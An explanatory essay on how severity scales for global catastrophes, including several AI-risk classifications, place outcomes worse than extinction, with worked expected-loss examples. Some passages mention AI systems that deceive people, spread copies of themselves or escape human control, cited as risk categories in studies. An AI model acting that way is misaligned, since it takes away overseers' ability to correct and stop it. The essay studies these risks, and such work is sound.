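# How catastrophe severity scales represent outcomes worse than extinction

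## What severity scales measure and where extinction sits on them

A severity scale assigns catastrophes a grade or number for how bad they would be, regardless of how likely they are. People who study nuclear war, engineered pandemics or advanced artificial intelligence need such a scale because probability alone is a poor way to rank risks. An unlikely war may deserve more attention than a likely flood. The usual way to combine severity and probability is to calculate the expected loss, by multiplying each outcome's probability by its shortfall in value from a stated reference outcome and adding the results. A 10% chance of losing 50 and a 1% chance of losing 500 both give an expected loss of 5.

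Many scales for global risks stop at human extinction, which seems a natural end point for counting deaths because no more people could die. Many people think some possible outcomes would be worse, however. The standard example is a long future in which vast numbers of beings live in misery, perhaps under a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. A worse-than-extinction outcome is any outcome ranked as worse than human extinction. How a scale treats such outcomes can change which risk ranks highest.

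### Orders, gaps and zeros

Some severity scales are ordinal, meaning that they rank outcomes without measuring how much worse one is than another. Nick Bostrom's grid of risks, which grades severity in words, is an example. An analyst can number the grades, say 4 for extinction and 5 for a long miserable future, but the numbers show only the order. Changing the 5 to 500 would preserve that order but multiply the product of grade and probability for the miserable future by 100, so comparing such products across outcomes is meaningless.

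On an interval scale, such as Celsius, the differences between values are meaningful but the zero is a convention. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. On a ratio scale, such as mass, zero means "none of it", so "twice as much" makes sense. Expected-value calculations need at least an interval scale. The value of a whole future is normally an interval quantity. A loss is a ratio quantity because a loss of zero means that the outcome equals the reference. "Twenty times the loss" is therefore meaningful even when "twenty times the value" depends on where the zero is set.

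A scale can assign numbers to outcomes by comparing them with gambles. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) gives a value of 1 to the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He gives 0 to guaranteed extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero with no morally valuable successor. A future has a value of 0.3 if someone judges it exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

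The method works only for moral views that satisfy the standard conditions of expected utility theory, such as being able to rank any two prospects, and MacAskill grants that reasonable views can violate them. For example, a view violates them if it ranks some outcomes below extinction at any probability, however small. Where the conditions hold, the numbers are unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change any ranking. The extinction anchor, the fixed point at which a scale places human extinction, is 0 by stipulation.

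Rearranging the gamble also allows values below zero. No mixture of a good future and extinction is as bad as an outcome worse than extinction, so extinction has to be the certain option, and the gamble is between the good future and the terrible outcome. Let extinction have the value 0, the good future 1 and the terrible outcome −m, and let q be the chance of the good future that makes the gamble exactly as good as certain extinction. Then q − (1 − q)m = 0, so m = q / (1 − q). Someone who requires a 50% chance of the good future values the terrible outcome at −1. Requiring 95% gives a value of −19, and requiring 99.9% gives −999. The number m is the outcome's depth, which is how far it lies below extinction in units of the gap between extinction and a good future.

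### Extinction as a yardstick

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys ways to define the events that researchers on global risk most want to prevent. She considers extinction alone too narrow, and also wants to include a war that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. The baseline for this fraction is extinction, so the value of the future is whatever would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. An agonising extinction would fall below this baseline, though probably not far below when the unit is an entire long future. Greaves points out that because the value of the future is defined as a difference, it doesn't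 presuppose a privileged zero.

Suppose a good future has value 1, extinction has value 0, and the good future is the expected one. Extinction then loses a fraction of 1, or all of the expected value. A bleak regime worth 0.05 loses 0.95, and an outcome at −m loses 1 + m, which is more than the entire expected value. Greaves suggests that 90% or 50% would be a reasonable threshold for "large", and all these losses pass either threshold. An outcome at −1,000 therefore gets the same label as extinction, so comparing the two requires keeping the fraction itself.

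Two of her thought experiments help to place hard cases. In the first, a global dictatorship takes over, with about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it before humanity dies out. If a dictatorship that lasts is worth −m and an overthrow restores a good future worth 1, the takeover is worth 0.01 − 0.99m. The severity of an event is often an average over what may follow it, so "apart from how likely" refers only to the likelihood of the event itself.

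In the second, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live lives of torture. The sadist then dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. If the recovered future still contributes close to 1 and the torture subtracts 3, the total is about −2, which is below extinction even though humanity recovers completely. Greaves would consider a permanence condition to exclude such cases, because nobody expects a short spike of this size in reality. That is sensible for a definition meant to focus attention, but a scale that grades outcomes by their total value has no similar reason to leave the case out.

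### Why some outcomes rank below extinction, and who doubts it

The case for values below zero is clearest for an outcome that contains only lives not worth living. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) reviews theories that disagree about a great deal, but several of them place such an outcome below zero. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare, so a population of people with negative welfare is worse than an empty world. Critical-level utilitarianism, in its usual form, subtracts a fixed positive amount from each person's welfare before adding up, which lowers the sum further, so even a future of lives slightly worth living can fall below zero. Under the procreation asymmetry, adding a happy life does not make an outcome better, but adding a miserable one makes it worse. A person can therefore accept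 that some outcomes have a depth greater than 0 without being a pessimist or giving suffering special weight.

Disagreement starts with futures that mix good and bad lives. Negative utilitarians count only suffering, so they prefer a future with no sentient beings to any future that contains suffering. Mogensen reports that few contemporary philosophers take this view seriously, and that it does not straightforwardly favour *human* extinction, since animals would go on suffering without us. The philosopher David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to be spared it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody misses out. He infers that any life with some suffering in it is worse for the person than never having existed. The philosopher Todd May argues that we should take the desirability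 of human extinction seriously because of the torment humans inflict on animals.

Mogensen thinks the step from the procreation asymmetry to "extinction would be better" is invalid, and his argument also bears on severity scales. Suppose Afryea has a welfare of 5 in every outcome. In outcome 1 she is alone. In outcome 2 Beom-seok and Csaba also exist, each at 1. In outcome 3 Beom-seok is at −1 and Csaba at 5. If adding lives worth living is neutral, outcome 1 is not better than outcome 2. Outcome 3 is plausibly better than outcome 2, because Csaba gains 4 and Beom-seok loses only 2. If outcome 1 were better than outcome 3, it would also be better than outcome 2, which it is not. So adding a miserable life alongside a good one need not make a world worse.

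The same argument works against Benatar. He accepts that a painless life of mild pleasure is no worse than non-existence. A life with one very happy period and one slightly painful period seems better than that mild life, so it cannot be worse than non-existence, unless no pain is ever worth bearing for greater happiness later.

In Mogensen's reconstruction, "neutral" has to mean neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. A future full of new people may then have no definite position relative to extinction, in which case no point on a line from 1 through 0 to −m can represent it.

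May's argument depends on unsettled facts. The United States raised nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007, and the writers Mogensen cites disagree about whether those birds have lives worth living. The choice of ethical theory can also change whether an effect counts as good or bad. If most wild animals fall below a positive critical level, as Mogensen finds disturbingly plausible, then the fact that humans shrink wild animal populations no longer counts against humanity.

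Judging that a particular outcome would be worse than extinction is different from judging that human survival as a whole would be, which depends on how likely the bad outcomes are. Mogensen calls survival "a kind of gamble" and compares the expected value of the future if humanity survives with the expected value if it does not. A person can put a permanent dictatorship at −1,000 and still hope that humanity survives, provided the dictatorship is improbable enough. Derek Parfit, whose late work Mogensen quotes, leaned towards optimism about survival as a whole, but claimed only that our descendants *might* make the future very good.

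For a pessimist who thinks no future is better than extinction, nothing sits at 1 on the scale and depth has no unit. Greaves runs into a similar problem and says openly that her definition assumes extinction to be enormously bad. Under that definition, an event qualifies if it lowers expected value by more than a set fraction of the gap between the expected future and extinction. If the expected future is worse than extinction, that gap is negative, and even an event that changes nothing qualifies, because a drop of 0 is more than, say, −0.5. People who doubt that extinction is bad need another benchmark, and she leaves open which.

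### Two risks and a break-even depth

In this example, a good future has a value of 1, extinction has a value of 0 and a worse-than-extinction outcome has a value of −m. Risk A is a 2% chance of extinction, and Risk B is a 0.1% chance of the worse outcome. These figures are invented for easy arithmetic and are not forecasts.

With the good future as the reference outcome, extinction is a loss of 1 − 0 = 1 and the worse outcome is a loss of 1 − (−m) = 1 + m. Risk A has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. Risk B has an expected loss of 0.001 × (1 + m), which is larger than Risk A's if m is greater than 19.

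| Depth m | Expected loss, Risk A | Expected loss, Risk B | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no worse than extinction) | 0.02 | 0.001 | A, by 20 times |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | A, by 10 times |
| 19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | equal |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.001 | B, by about 50 times |

At a depth of 1, the worse outcome is as far below extinction as the good future is above it, and Risk A still has ten times the expected loss of the other risk. The two risks have equal expected losses at m = 19. The break-even depth is the depth at which a rarer worse-than-extinction risk has the same expected loss as a likelier extinction risk.

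If p is the probability of extinction and r is the probability of the worse outcome, Risk B outranks Risk A only if r(1 + m) > p, so the depth m must exceed p/r − 1. Here p/r is 20, so the break-even depth is 19. If Risk B were ten times rarer, at 0.01%, the ratio would be 200 and the break-even depth 199. If it were as likely as extinction, any depth above 0 would be enough. A tenfold error in r therefore changes the break-even depth by about a factor of ten. This is a problem because small probabilities of unprecedented events are the ones people estimate worst.

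In draft work on moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering deserve around 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. On those weights, a future with as much suffering as the good future has happiness would have a depth of 4 to 10. Risk B would then have an expected loss of 0.005 to 0.011, still less than Risk A's. If the miserable future were five times as populous, even the lowest weight would give a depth of 20, just past break-even. MacAskill suspects, though he is "far from certain", that work on making good futures better generally has priority over work on s-risks. His only reason that concerns severity is the moderate weight on suffering. He also expects people to create bads less often than they forgo goods, and thinks it is difficult to find anything useful to do about s-risks.

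The break-even depth of 19 also depends on the assumption that averting either risk leads to the good future, which may overstate the loss from Risk A. MacAskill notes that a world which needs saving from extinction is more likely to be uncoordinated or badly run, so the future gained by saving it may be worth less than average. If it is worth only 0.5, the expected loss from Risk A falls to 0.01 and the break-even depth to 9. Measuring every loss from the best feasible future is an error in the other direction. MacAskill thinks a surviving humanity should expect less than a tenth of that future's value. If the reference is set at 10 good futures, Risk A has an expected loss of 0.2, Risk B has one of 0.001 × (10 + m), and the break-even depth rises to 190. But preventing extinction does not guarantee the best feasible future, so a decision-maker should measure each loss from what would happen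 if the risk did not come true.

Suppose next that the scale has a floor, a lowest possible value of −F. The largest loss it allows is then 1 + F, so the worst outcome counts for at most 1 + F extinctions. A scale that ends at extinction has F = 0, and on it a galaxy of torture counts for one extinction. With F = 10, the limit is 11, and the expected loss from Risk B can't exceed 0.011. That is less than the expected loss from Risk A, even if the outcome's depth without the floor would be a million. More generally, if extinction is at least 1 + F times as likely as the worse outcome, the worse outcome can't rank as the greater risk, however terrible it would be.

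### What the minus sign does

The negative number is not what makes a worse-than-extinction outcome count for so much. Suppose a planner can remove only one of the two risks, and let m be 100. Removing Risk A leaves a 99.9% chance of the good future and a 0.1% chance of −100, worth 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899. Removing Risk B leaves a 98% chance of the good future and a 2% chance of extinction, worth 0.98. The planner should remove Risk B, which is better by 0.081.

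Adding 100 to every value makes the worst outcome 0, extinction 100 and the good future 101, so no value is negative. Removing Risk A is then worth 100.899 and removing Risk B 100.98. The margin is still 0.081 because the probabilities in each option add up to 1, so a constant added to every outcome adds the same amount to every option. Multiplying all the values by 10 would increase the margin to 0.81 without changing the choice.

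Fragments of options behave differently because their probabilities add up to less than 1. Many people score a risk by multiplying its probability by the value of the outcome, but "a 2% chance of extinction" is a fragment with a total probability of only 0.02. On the original scale, Risk A scores 0.02 × 0 = 0, and it would still score 0 if the chance of extinction were 50%. Risk B scores −0.1, and it would look worse than Risk A at any depth above zero, even 0.01, where its outcome is barely worse than extinction and twenty times less likely. On the shifted scale the problem is reversed, with Risk B scoring 0.001 × 0 = 0 and Risk A scoring 0.02 × 100 = 2. Multiplying probabilities by losses avoids both problems, because a loss is a difference between two values and the added constant cancels out.

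Logarithmic scores cause a related problem. They suit death tolls, where each step up can stand for ten times as many dead, but zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm. The logarithm of the loss, 1 + m, can be used instead, since the loss is always positive for these outcomes. Extinction then scores 0 and a depth of 999 scores 3. These scores work for drawing a chart, but anyone weighting outcomes by probability has to convert them back to plain losses first. Otherwise extinction, with a score of 0, again adds nothing to the total.

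Scores that multiply several factors fail in a different way. MacAskill and Moorhouse model a future's value as a product of independent factors, each between 0 and 1, to show how easily a future can fall short. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, since a single low factor drags down the whole product. This serves their purpose, but the product can never be negative. Allowing negative factors makes matters worse, because two factors at −0.5 multiply to +0.25, so a future that goes badly in two ways can get a positive score.

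A scale that multiplies factors can represent outcomes worse than extinction if only one factor can be negative. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to MacAskill's series, approximates the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability of surviving the century without a near-total loss of value and F is the expected value of the future given survival. Extinction has a value of 0 in this model, and a higher risk of it lowers S. If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, the product is 0.08, and raising S to 1 increases it to 0.1. If F is −0.1 instead, the product is −0.08, and raising S to 1 lowers it to −0.1, so in that case preventing extinction makes the expected future worse.

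## Verbal categories in Bostrom's risk grid and Soares's list of AI outcomes

The best-known severity scale for global risks uses words instead of numbers. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2002), describes a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Bostrom's grid omits probability and has three levels of scope (personal, local and global) and two of intensity (endurable and terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom called the risks in the global terminal cell existential risks.

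In Bostrom's grid, a "terminal" risk either annihilates its victims or cripples them so badly that they permanently lose most of their chance of the life they aspire to. For one person, his examples include death, severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison. Bostrom separates terminal risks from "endurable" ones by whether the victims can recover. He wrote that a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be "extremely horrible" but that humanity as a whole could recover, so it counts as endurable.

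The grid has only two grades, so it cannot rank any outcome below extinction, and a future of permanent torture shares a cell with a sudden, painless end. Bostrom did divide that cell further. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In "crunches" humanity survives but never develops into something greater, in "shrieks" it develops but only in an extremely narrow form, and in "whimpers" the things we value gradually dwindle to almost nothing. The last three categories all describe how much good the future lacks. A miserable future belongs in one of them because it lacks nearly all of that good, but the misery itself does not make its grade any worse.

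Bostrom also stated that his definition of bangs assumes that being alive is not worse than never existing. In Greek myth, Silenus tells King Midas that people would be better off never existing. If Silenus was right, Bostrom reasoned, humanity would not suffer a disaster by collectively choosing to stop reproducing.

### The bracketed grade

The 2013 version of Bostrom's grid, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, has four labels on its severity axis: imperceptible, endurable, crushing and, in brackets, "hellish". The note under the figure defines only the first three. Imperceptible harm is barely noticeable. Endurable harm is significant but doesn't completely ruin quality of life. Crushing harm causes "death or a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life".

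In an endnote explaining the fourth label, Bostrom writes that, according to some theories of value, some states are much worse than death or nonexistence, such as horrible incurable diseases. One could therefore extend the axis in principle, but he does not explore this possibility in the article.

The categories "crushing" and "hellish" overlap. Permanent worldwide torture is a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life, so it meets the definition of "crushing", but it also seems to be what "hellish" is meant to describe. The article doesn't mark a boundary between the two, and Bostrom doesn't need one for his purposes, because he defines existential risks as those with *at least* crushing severity and at least pan-generational scope, meaning that they affect all or almost all future generations. Extinction and hellish outcomes both qualify. He calls the existential catastrophes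 that leave humanity alive "of comparable seriousness" to extinction because they could involve similarly enormous losses of expected value.

At a fixed probability, a risk in the grid becomes more serious as it moves up in scope or to the right in severity. If one risk is broader and the other more severe, the grid does not rank them. The scope axis also combines two different measures, a problem that IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* raises about a related version of the grid. Personal, local and global describe how far harm spreads in space, while "transgenerational" describes how long it lasts. A century of torture for everyone alive and mild oppression for every future generation differ in both respects, but a single scope axis cannot show the two differences separately.

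### How maxipok treats Risks A and B

Bostrom recommends a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. His argument for it uses numbers that are not in the grid. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it could hold at least 10^16 more lives of normal length. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, is then worth 10^8 lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people.

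That calculation counts the good lives that would never happen. This covers the whole loss from extinction, apart from the manner of dying, but only part of the loss from a hellish future, because it leaves out the bad lives that would happen instead. Maxipok simplifies further by sorting every outcome into OK or not OK.

Risks A and B from the earlier example (a 2% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something worse) show the drawback of the simplification. The table adds two invented policies. The "fail-safe" causes extinction whenever the worse outcome would otherwise have occurred. The "trade" halves the chance of extinction but raises the chance of the worse outcome from 0.1% to 1%. The last column gives the expected loss at a depth of 100.

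| Option | Good future | Extinction | Worse outcome | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 97.9% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.121 |
| Remove Risk A | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.101 |
| Remove Risk B | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0.020 |
| Fail-safe | 97.9% | 2.1% | 0% | 0.021 |
| Trade | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.020 |

A planner who follows maxipok needs only the column for the good future, and so would remove Risk A first whatever the depth. Minimizing expected loss favors removing Risk A only when the depth is below the break-even value of 19.

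Maxipok is a worse guide to the two invented policies. The fail-safe has no value under maxipok because it leaves the chance of an OK outcome at 97.9%, but at this depth it removes more than four-fifths of the expected loss. The trade raises that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, so it ranks above doing nothing under maxipok. Yet its expected loss is more than eight times that of doing nothing, and the trade is a mistake at any depth above about 0.11, where the "worse" outcome is hardly worse than extinction.

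Bostrom notes that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it pre-empted a worse one. The fail-safe is an example. He therefore accepts that existential catastrophes can differ in badness, but a planner who considers only the chance of an OK outcome would ignore the difference.

Bostrom contrasts maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction, since a physical catastrophe that began in a distant galaxy might reach Earth at any moment. If extinction is the worst case, every action shares it, and maximin means choosing whatever brings the most benefit if the end is near. Maximin then implies that we should all start partying, which Bostrom calls implausible. But if a hellish outcome is possible, extinction is no longer the worst case. Maximin then means making the hellish outcome impossible, even if its probability is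 one in a trillion and the only way to exclude it is certain extinction. The gap between extinction and hell can therefore override everything else under maximin, whereas maxipok gives it no weight.

The defence of maxipok is that it was meant only as a rule of thumb. Bostrom says that it is not a principle of absolute validity, and he offers it as an aid to setting priorities for people who might otherwise direct their altruism to "feel-good projects". Grouping extinction and hell together does little harm when the choice is between existential safety and ordinary charity, since existential safety covers both, or when the same work reduces the risk of both. The rule fails when someone has to choose which existential catastrophe to prevent, or can lower the chance of one by raising the chance of another.

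### An empty universe as zero

Nate Soares's 2022 essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* does separate extinction from worse outcomes. Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, sorts the long-run results of AI into seven categories. A Strong Utopia achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value. A Weak Utopia loses more than 5% of that value but is at least as good as a universe full of glorious, merely human civilisations. A Pretty Good future is worse than that but at least as good as a universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.

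The next two categories, Conscious Meh and Unconscious Meh, are worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe. Conscious Meh contains a great deal of conscious experience, and Unconscious Meh contains little or none, as when an AI converts everything within reach into tiny, pointless molecular shapes. A Weak Dystopia is worse than an empty universe, and a Strong Dystopia is about as bad as physics allows.

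The zero therefore lies at an empty universe, along the lower edge of the Meh categories. In many AI scenarios, extinction also lies there, because an AI that kills everyone and leaves only lifeless machinery leaves a universe with about the same value as an empty one. Extinction can rank above or below zero if the AI fills space with minds of its own. Human extinction followed by trillions of suffering digital minds is a dystopia on Soares's list, and human extinction followed by flourishing successors could be a good outcome. MacAskill's definition of extinction avoids the problem in the second case by requiring that no morally valuable successor remains. Soares avoids it by grading what the universe ends up containing, whoever lives in it.

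On this list, Risk A is a chance of Unconscious Meh, if nothing sentient follows humanity, and Risk B is a chance of dystopia. Unlike maxipok, the list ranks dystopia below Unconscious Meh, but this ranking is not enough to decide which risk to remove.

Its categories are also far more precise at the top than at the bottom. If the best possible future has a value of 1, a 10% chance of Strong Utopia adds between 0.095 and 0.1 to the expected value. A 10% chance of Weak Dystopia could subtract almost nothing or as much as 100, because the category runs from just below an empty universe to just short of the worst that physics permits. Someone who assigned an exact probability to each of the seven categories would still have to decide how bad the dystopias are before calculating an expected value.

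### Three recent AI classifications

Bostrom's bracketed grade has had little influence on classifications of AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, sorts risks by severity into individual and local, catastrophic, and existential. Catastrophic risks affect roughly a tenth or more of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. Existential risks are those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. The chapter includes Bostrom's later grid, with a caption defining imperceptible, endurable and crushing.

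Grey and Segerie discuss suffering risks in an optional note, calling them a special class of existential risk that might involve trillions of sentient beings. One of their examples is "digital slavery", in which artificial minds work under terrible conditions because it is efficient. A second optional note covers people who are safe and comfortable but lose their purpose because machines outperform them at everything. Neither note adds a grade to the scale, so a reader using its three grades would give astronomical suffering the same grade as extinction.

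Sorting by recoverability can also rank an outcome as milder than extinction when it is worse, because permanence and badness usually go together but not always. Greaves's case of the sadist, in which humanity recovers fully but the torture still makes the total value lower than extinction would, would count as catastrophic, one grade milder than extinction. Bostrom's 2002 grid has the same weakness, since a global horror that ends counts as "endurable".

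Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote a "playbook" on loss of control, the situation in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The playbook uses three classes. Deviation covers small, easily contained harm. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can eventually contain at a high cost. Strict loss of control covers events that cause "maximum damage or suffering" and that nobody can contain, "notably the extinction of humanity".

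The word "suffering" allows for outcomes worse than extinction, but the method behind the classes makes them hard to include. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. They kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic impact, which they used as a proxy for severity. The four that end in human extinction make up the Strict class. The playbook acknowledges that this may distort the results, because extinction is clear-cut and easier to calculate than other outcomes. The economic impact of a permanent, miserable dictatorship is much harder to estimate. Using economic impact might even make a worse outcome look less severe, since a world of digital slaves could be enormously productive.

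The playbook's graph also shows why a number on an axis is not always a quantity that anyone can multiply. Severity runs from 0, for a loss of $1, to 100, for a loss of $550 trillion, and the scale between them is logarithmic:

severity = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The threshold between Deviation and Bounded loss of control, about $1.4 billion, scores 62. A loss of $30 billion, the smallest among the plotted scenarios, scores about 71. Multiplying probability by score would rank a 2% chance of this loss (1.42) above a 1% chance of a disaster that scores 100 (1). In dollars, the expected losses are $600 million for the first risk and $5.5 trillion for the second.

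The formula can give scores above 100. If an outcome had a depth of 999, and so counted as a thousand times the loss from extinction, it would score about 120. The graph stops at extinction because none of the scenarios is worse than that. The playbook's suggestions for better measures include wellbeing and a number between 0 and 1 for how badly an event affects each person's health. The health number would again leave no obvious place for a life worse than death.

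In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat existential catastrophe as "a family of endpoints" rather than a linear scale of damage, and define three. Human extinction means no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. Irreversible civilisational collapse means humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means people permanently lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and any realistic way of regaining it.

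They describe the state of the world with three separate entries: biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency. These need not share a scale, and the authors say the list does not measure severity. Their reason is that deaths alone are a poor guide. Survivors of a catastrophe with extraordinary mortality may be able to rebuild, while a large and healthy population may have permanently lost control of its future.

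Recording survival, capacity and agency improves on a scale of deaths, but none of the three entries measures how well or badly people live. Suppose one AI keeps eight billion people in comfort but allows them no influence, and another keeps eight billion in agony. Both worlds are cases of permanent disempowerment and could have identical entries, but only the second is clearly worse than extinction. A fourth entry for welfare would separate them, although someone would still have to decide how much agony outweighs survival.

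For probability calculations, Sienicki and Sienicki combine the three endpoints into a single event, which occurs if at least one of them does. They warn against multiplying the probabilities of avoiding each endpoint, because they do not assume that the endpoints are independent. If each has a 10% probability, the chance of at least one is 10% when they always occur together and 30% when no two ever do. The combined event is useful for estimating how likely an existential catastrophe is. But setting priorities by minimising its probability would mean following maxipok and losing the distinctions that the family of endpoints was meant to keep.

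### What an order can settle

An ordinal scale can sometimes show which of two options is better without assigning numbers to outcomes, provided that it has a separate grade for outcomes worse than extinction. Suppose a planner knows only that the good future is better than extinction and that extinction is better than the third outcome. The planner can compare two options by how likely each is to turn out at least as well as each grade. If one option is never less likely than the other to do so, and is more likely for at least one grade, it has the higher expected value under any set of numbers that preserves the order. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance.

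The fail-safe and doing nothing both give a 97.9% chance of the good future, so they tie under maxipok. But the chance of an outcome no worse than extinction is 100% with the fail-safe and 99.9% without it, so the fail-safe is better however much worse than extinction the remaining outcome is. Adding one grade for outcomes worse than extinction breaks the tie without requiring a numerical estimate of how bad they are.

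Removing Risk A and removing Risk B can't be ranked in this way. Removing Risk A gives a better chance of the good future (99.9% against 98%), but removing Risk B gives a better chance of avoiding anything worse than extinction (100% against 99.9%). Which is better depends on the sizes of the gaps between the grades. An ordinal scale leaves these out, so it can't give an expected loss. The order of the grades doesn't settle the trade either, although few people who believe in worse-than-extinction outcomes would put their depth at less than 0.11.

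Dominance also requires assuming that the outcomes within a grade are equally bad, or at least that the options being compared make the same ones likely. This is a strong assumption for a grade as wide as "hellish" or Weak Dystopia, since a policy that turned a short dystopia into an endless one would leave the grade unchanged.

Those who prefer verbal categories have good reasons for accepting these limits. Bostrom thinks most of the existential risk in the coming century may come from speculative scenarios whose probabilities no rigorous method can determine, and he declines to settle which theory of value is correct. People who disagree about depth by a factor of a thousand can still use the same grid. Stix and colleagues say the boundaries between their classes are inexact and serve to give people intuitions for talking about loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that keeping the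 endpoints separate stops an argument from shifting unnoticed from serious harm to the elimination of humanity. A figure such as "depth 340" would add no knowledge, and readers might mistake it for a measurement.

An agency that can afford to remove only one of the two risks has to choose between them, even when the scale doesn't show which to remove. If it picks Risk A in order to minimise expected loss, it has acted as if the depth were at most 19. This is true even if the agency doesn't write the number down, and leaving it out makes the judgement harder for anyone else to challenge.

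A range is often a better response to uncertainty than a single figure or a ranking alone. Suppose the agency's advisers agree only that the depth is between 5 and 500. If extinction is twice as likely as the worse outcome, the break-even depth is 1, and the worse outcome is the greater risk throughout the range. If extinction is a thousand times as likely, the break-even depth is 999, and extinction is the greater risk throughout. At Risk A's odds of twenty to one, the break-even depth of 19 falls inside the range, so which risk is greater depends on the depth, and the advisers have to debate it.

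## The five-level severity scale in a 2026 survey of AI experts

A survey can collect probability estimates from far more advisers than one agency employs, but only for outcomes that its questions distinguish. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

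The survey covered 24 risks, from toxic content and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. An expert who gave 30 points to level 4 saw a 30% chance that the risk would cause severe harm by 2030. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They answered once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts.

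A rubric defines the levels for ten kinds of harm. These are three of them, slightly shortened:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
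| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an "existential threat to humanity" | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Level 5 is the top category, the worst grade on the scale, and covers every outcome beyond a threshold. For deaths, the threshold is about one in 8,000 people worldwide. Extinction and anything worse than extinction both score 5.

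### From five levels to one number

Scoring the levels from 1 to 5 and weighting each score by its probability turns an expert's answer into a single number. Suppose an expert assigns a probability of 5% to negligible harm, 15% to minor, 30% to substantial, 30% to severe and 20% to catastrophic. The mean is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.45. Averaging the experts' means gives a mean severity for the risk.

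Under business as usual, two of the top-ranked risks have the same mean, 3.49. One is "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that can deceive people, develop weapons or spread copies of themselves. The other is "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to deploy AI and release unsafe systems. But the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and competitive dynamics only 16.6%.

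The means can still be equal because the remaining points were distributed differently across the other four levels. Without level 5, the average is about 3.19 for competitive dynamics, since (3.49 − 5 × 0.166) / 0.834 = 3.19, and about 3.08 for dangerous capabilities. For competitive dynamics, somewhat worse harm in the ordinary case offsets a smaller chance of catastrophe. The size of that offset depends entirely on the scores assigned to the levels.

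Those scores are hard to defend as a measure of loss because they treat ordinal categories as evenly spaced, although the financial thresholds mostly rise a hundredfold at each step. A risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm has a mean score of 3, and so does a risk with a 50% chance of level 1 harm and a 50% chance of level 5. If the harm is financial, the first costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion, which is at least 500 times as much.

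Saeri and colleagues publish the probability of catastrophic harm alongside the mean. The study's online dashboard, from the research group MIT FutureTech, shows how the experts spread their points over all five levels, so readers who disagree with the scores can recalculate the mean with different ones.

### Rescoring the catastrophic level

Suppose level 5 scores s instead of 5, and the other four levels keep their scores. Each outcome at level 5 then adds s − 5 more than before, so

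new mean = published mean + (s − 5) × probability of level 5.

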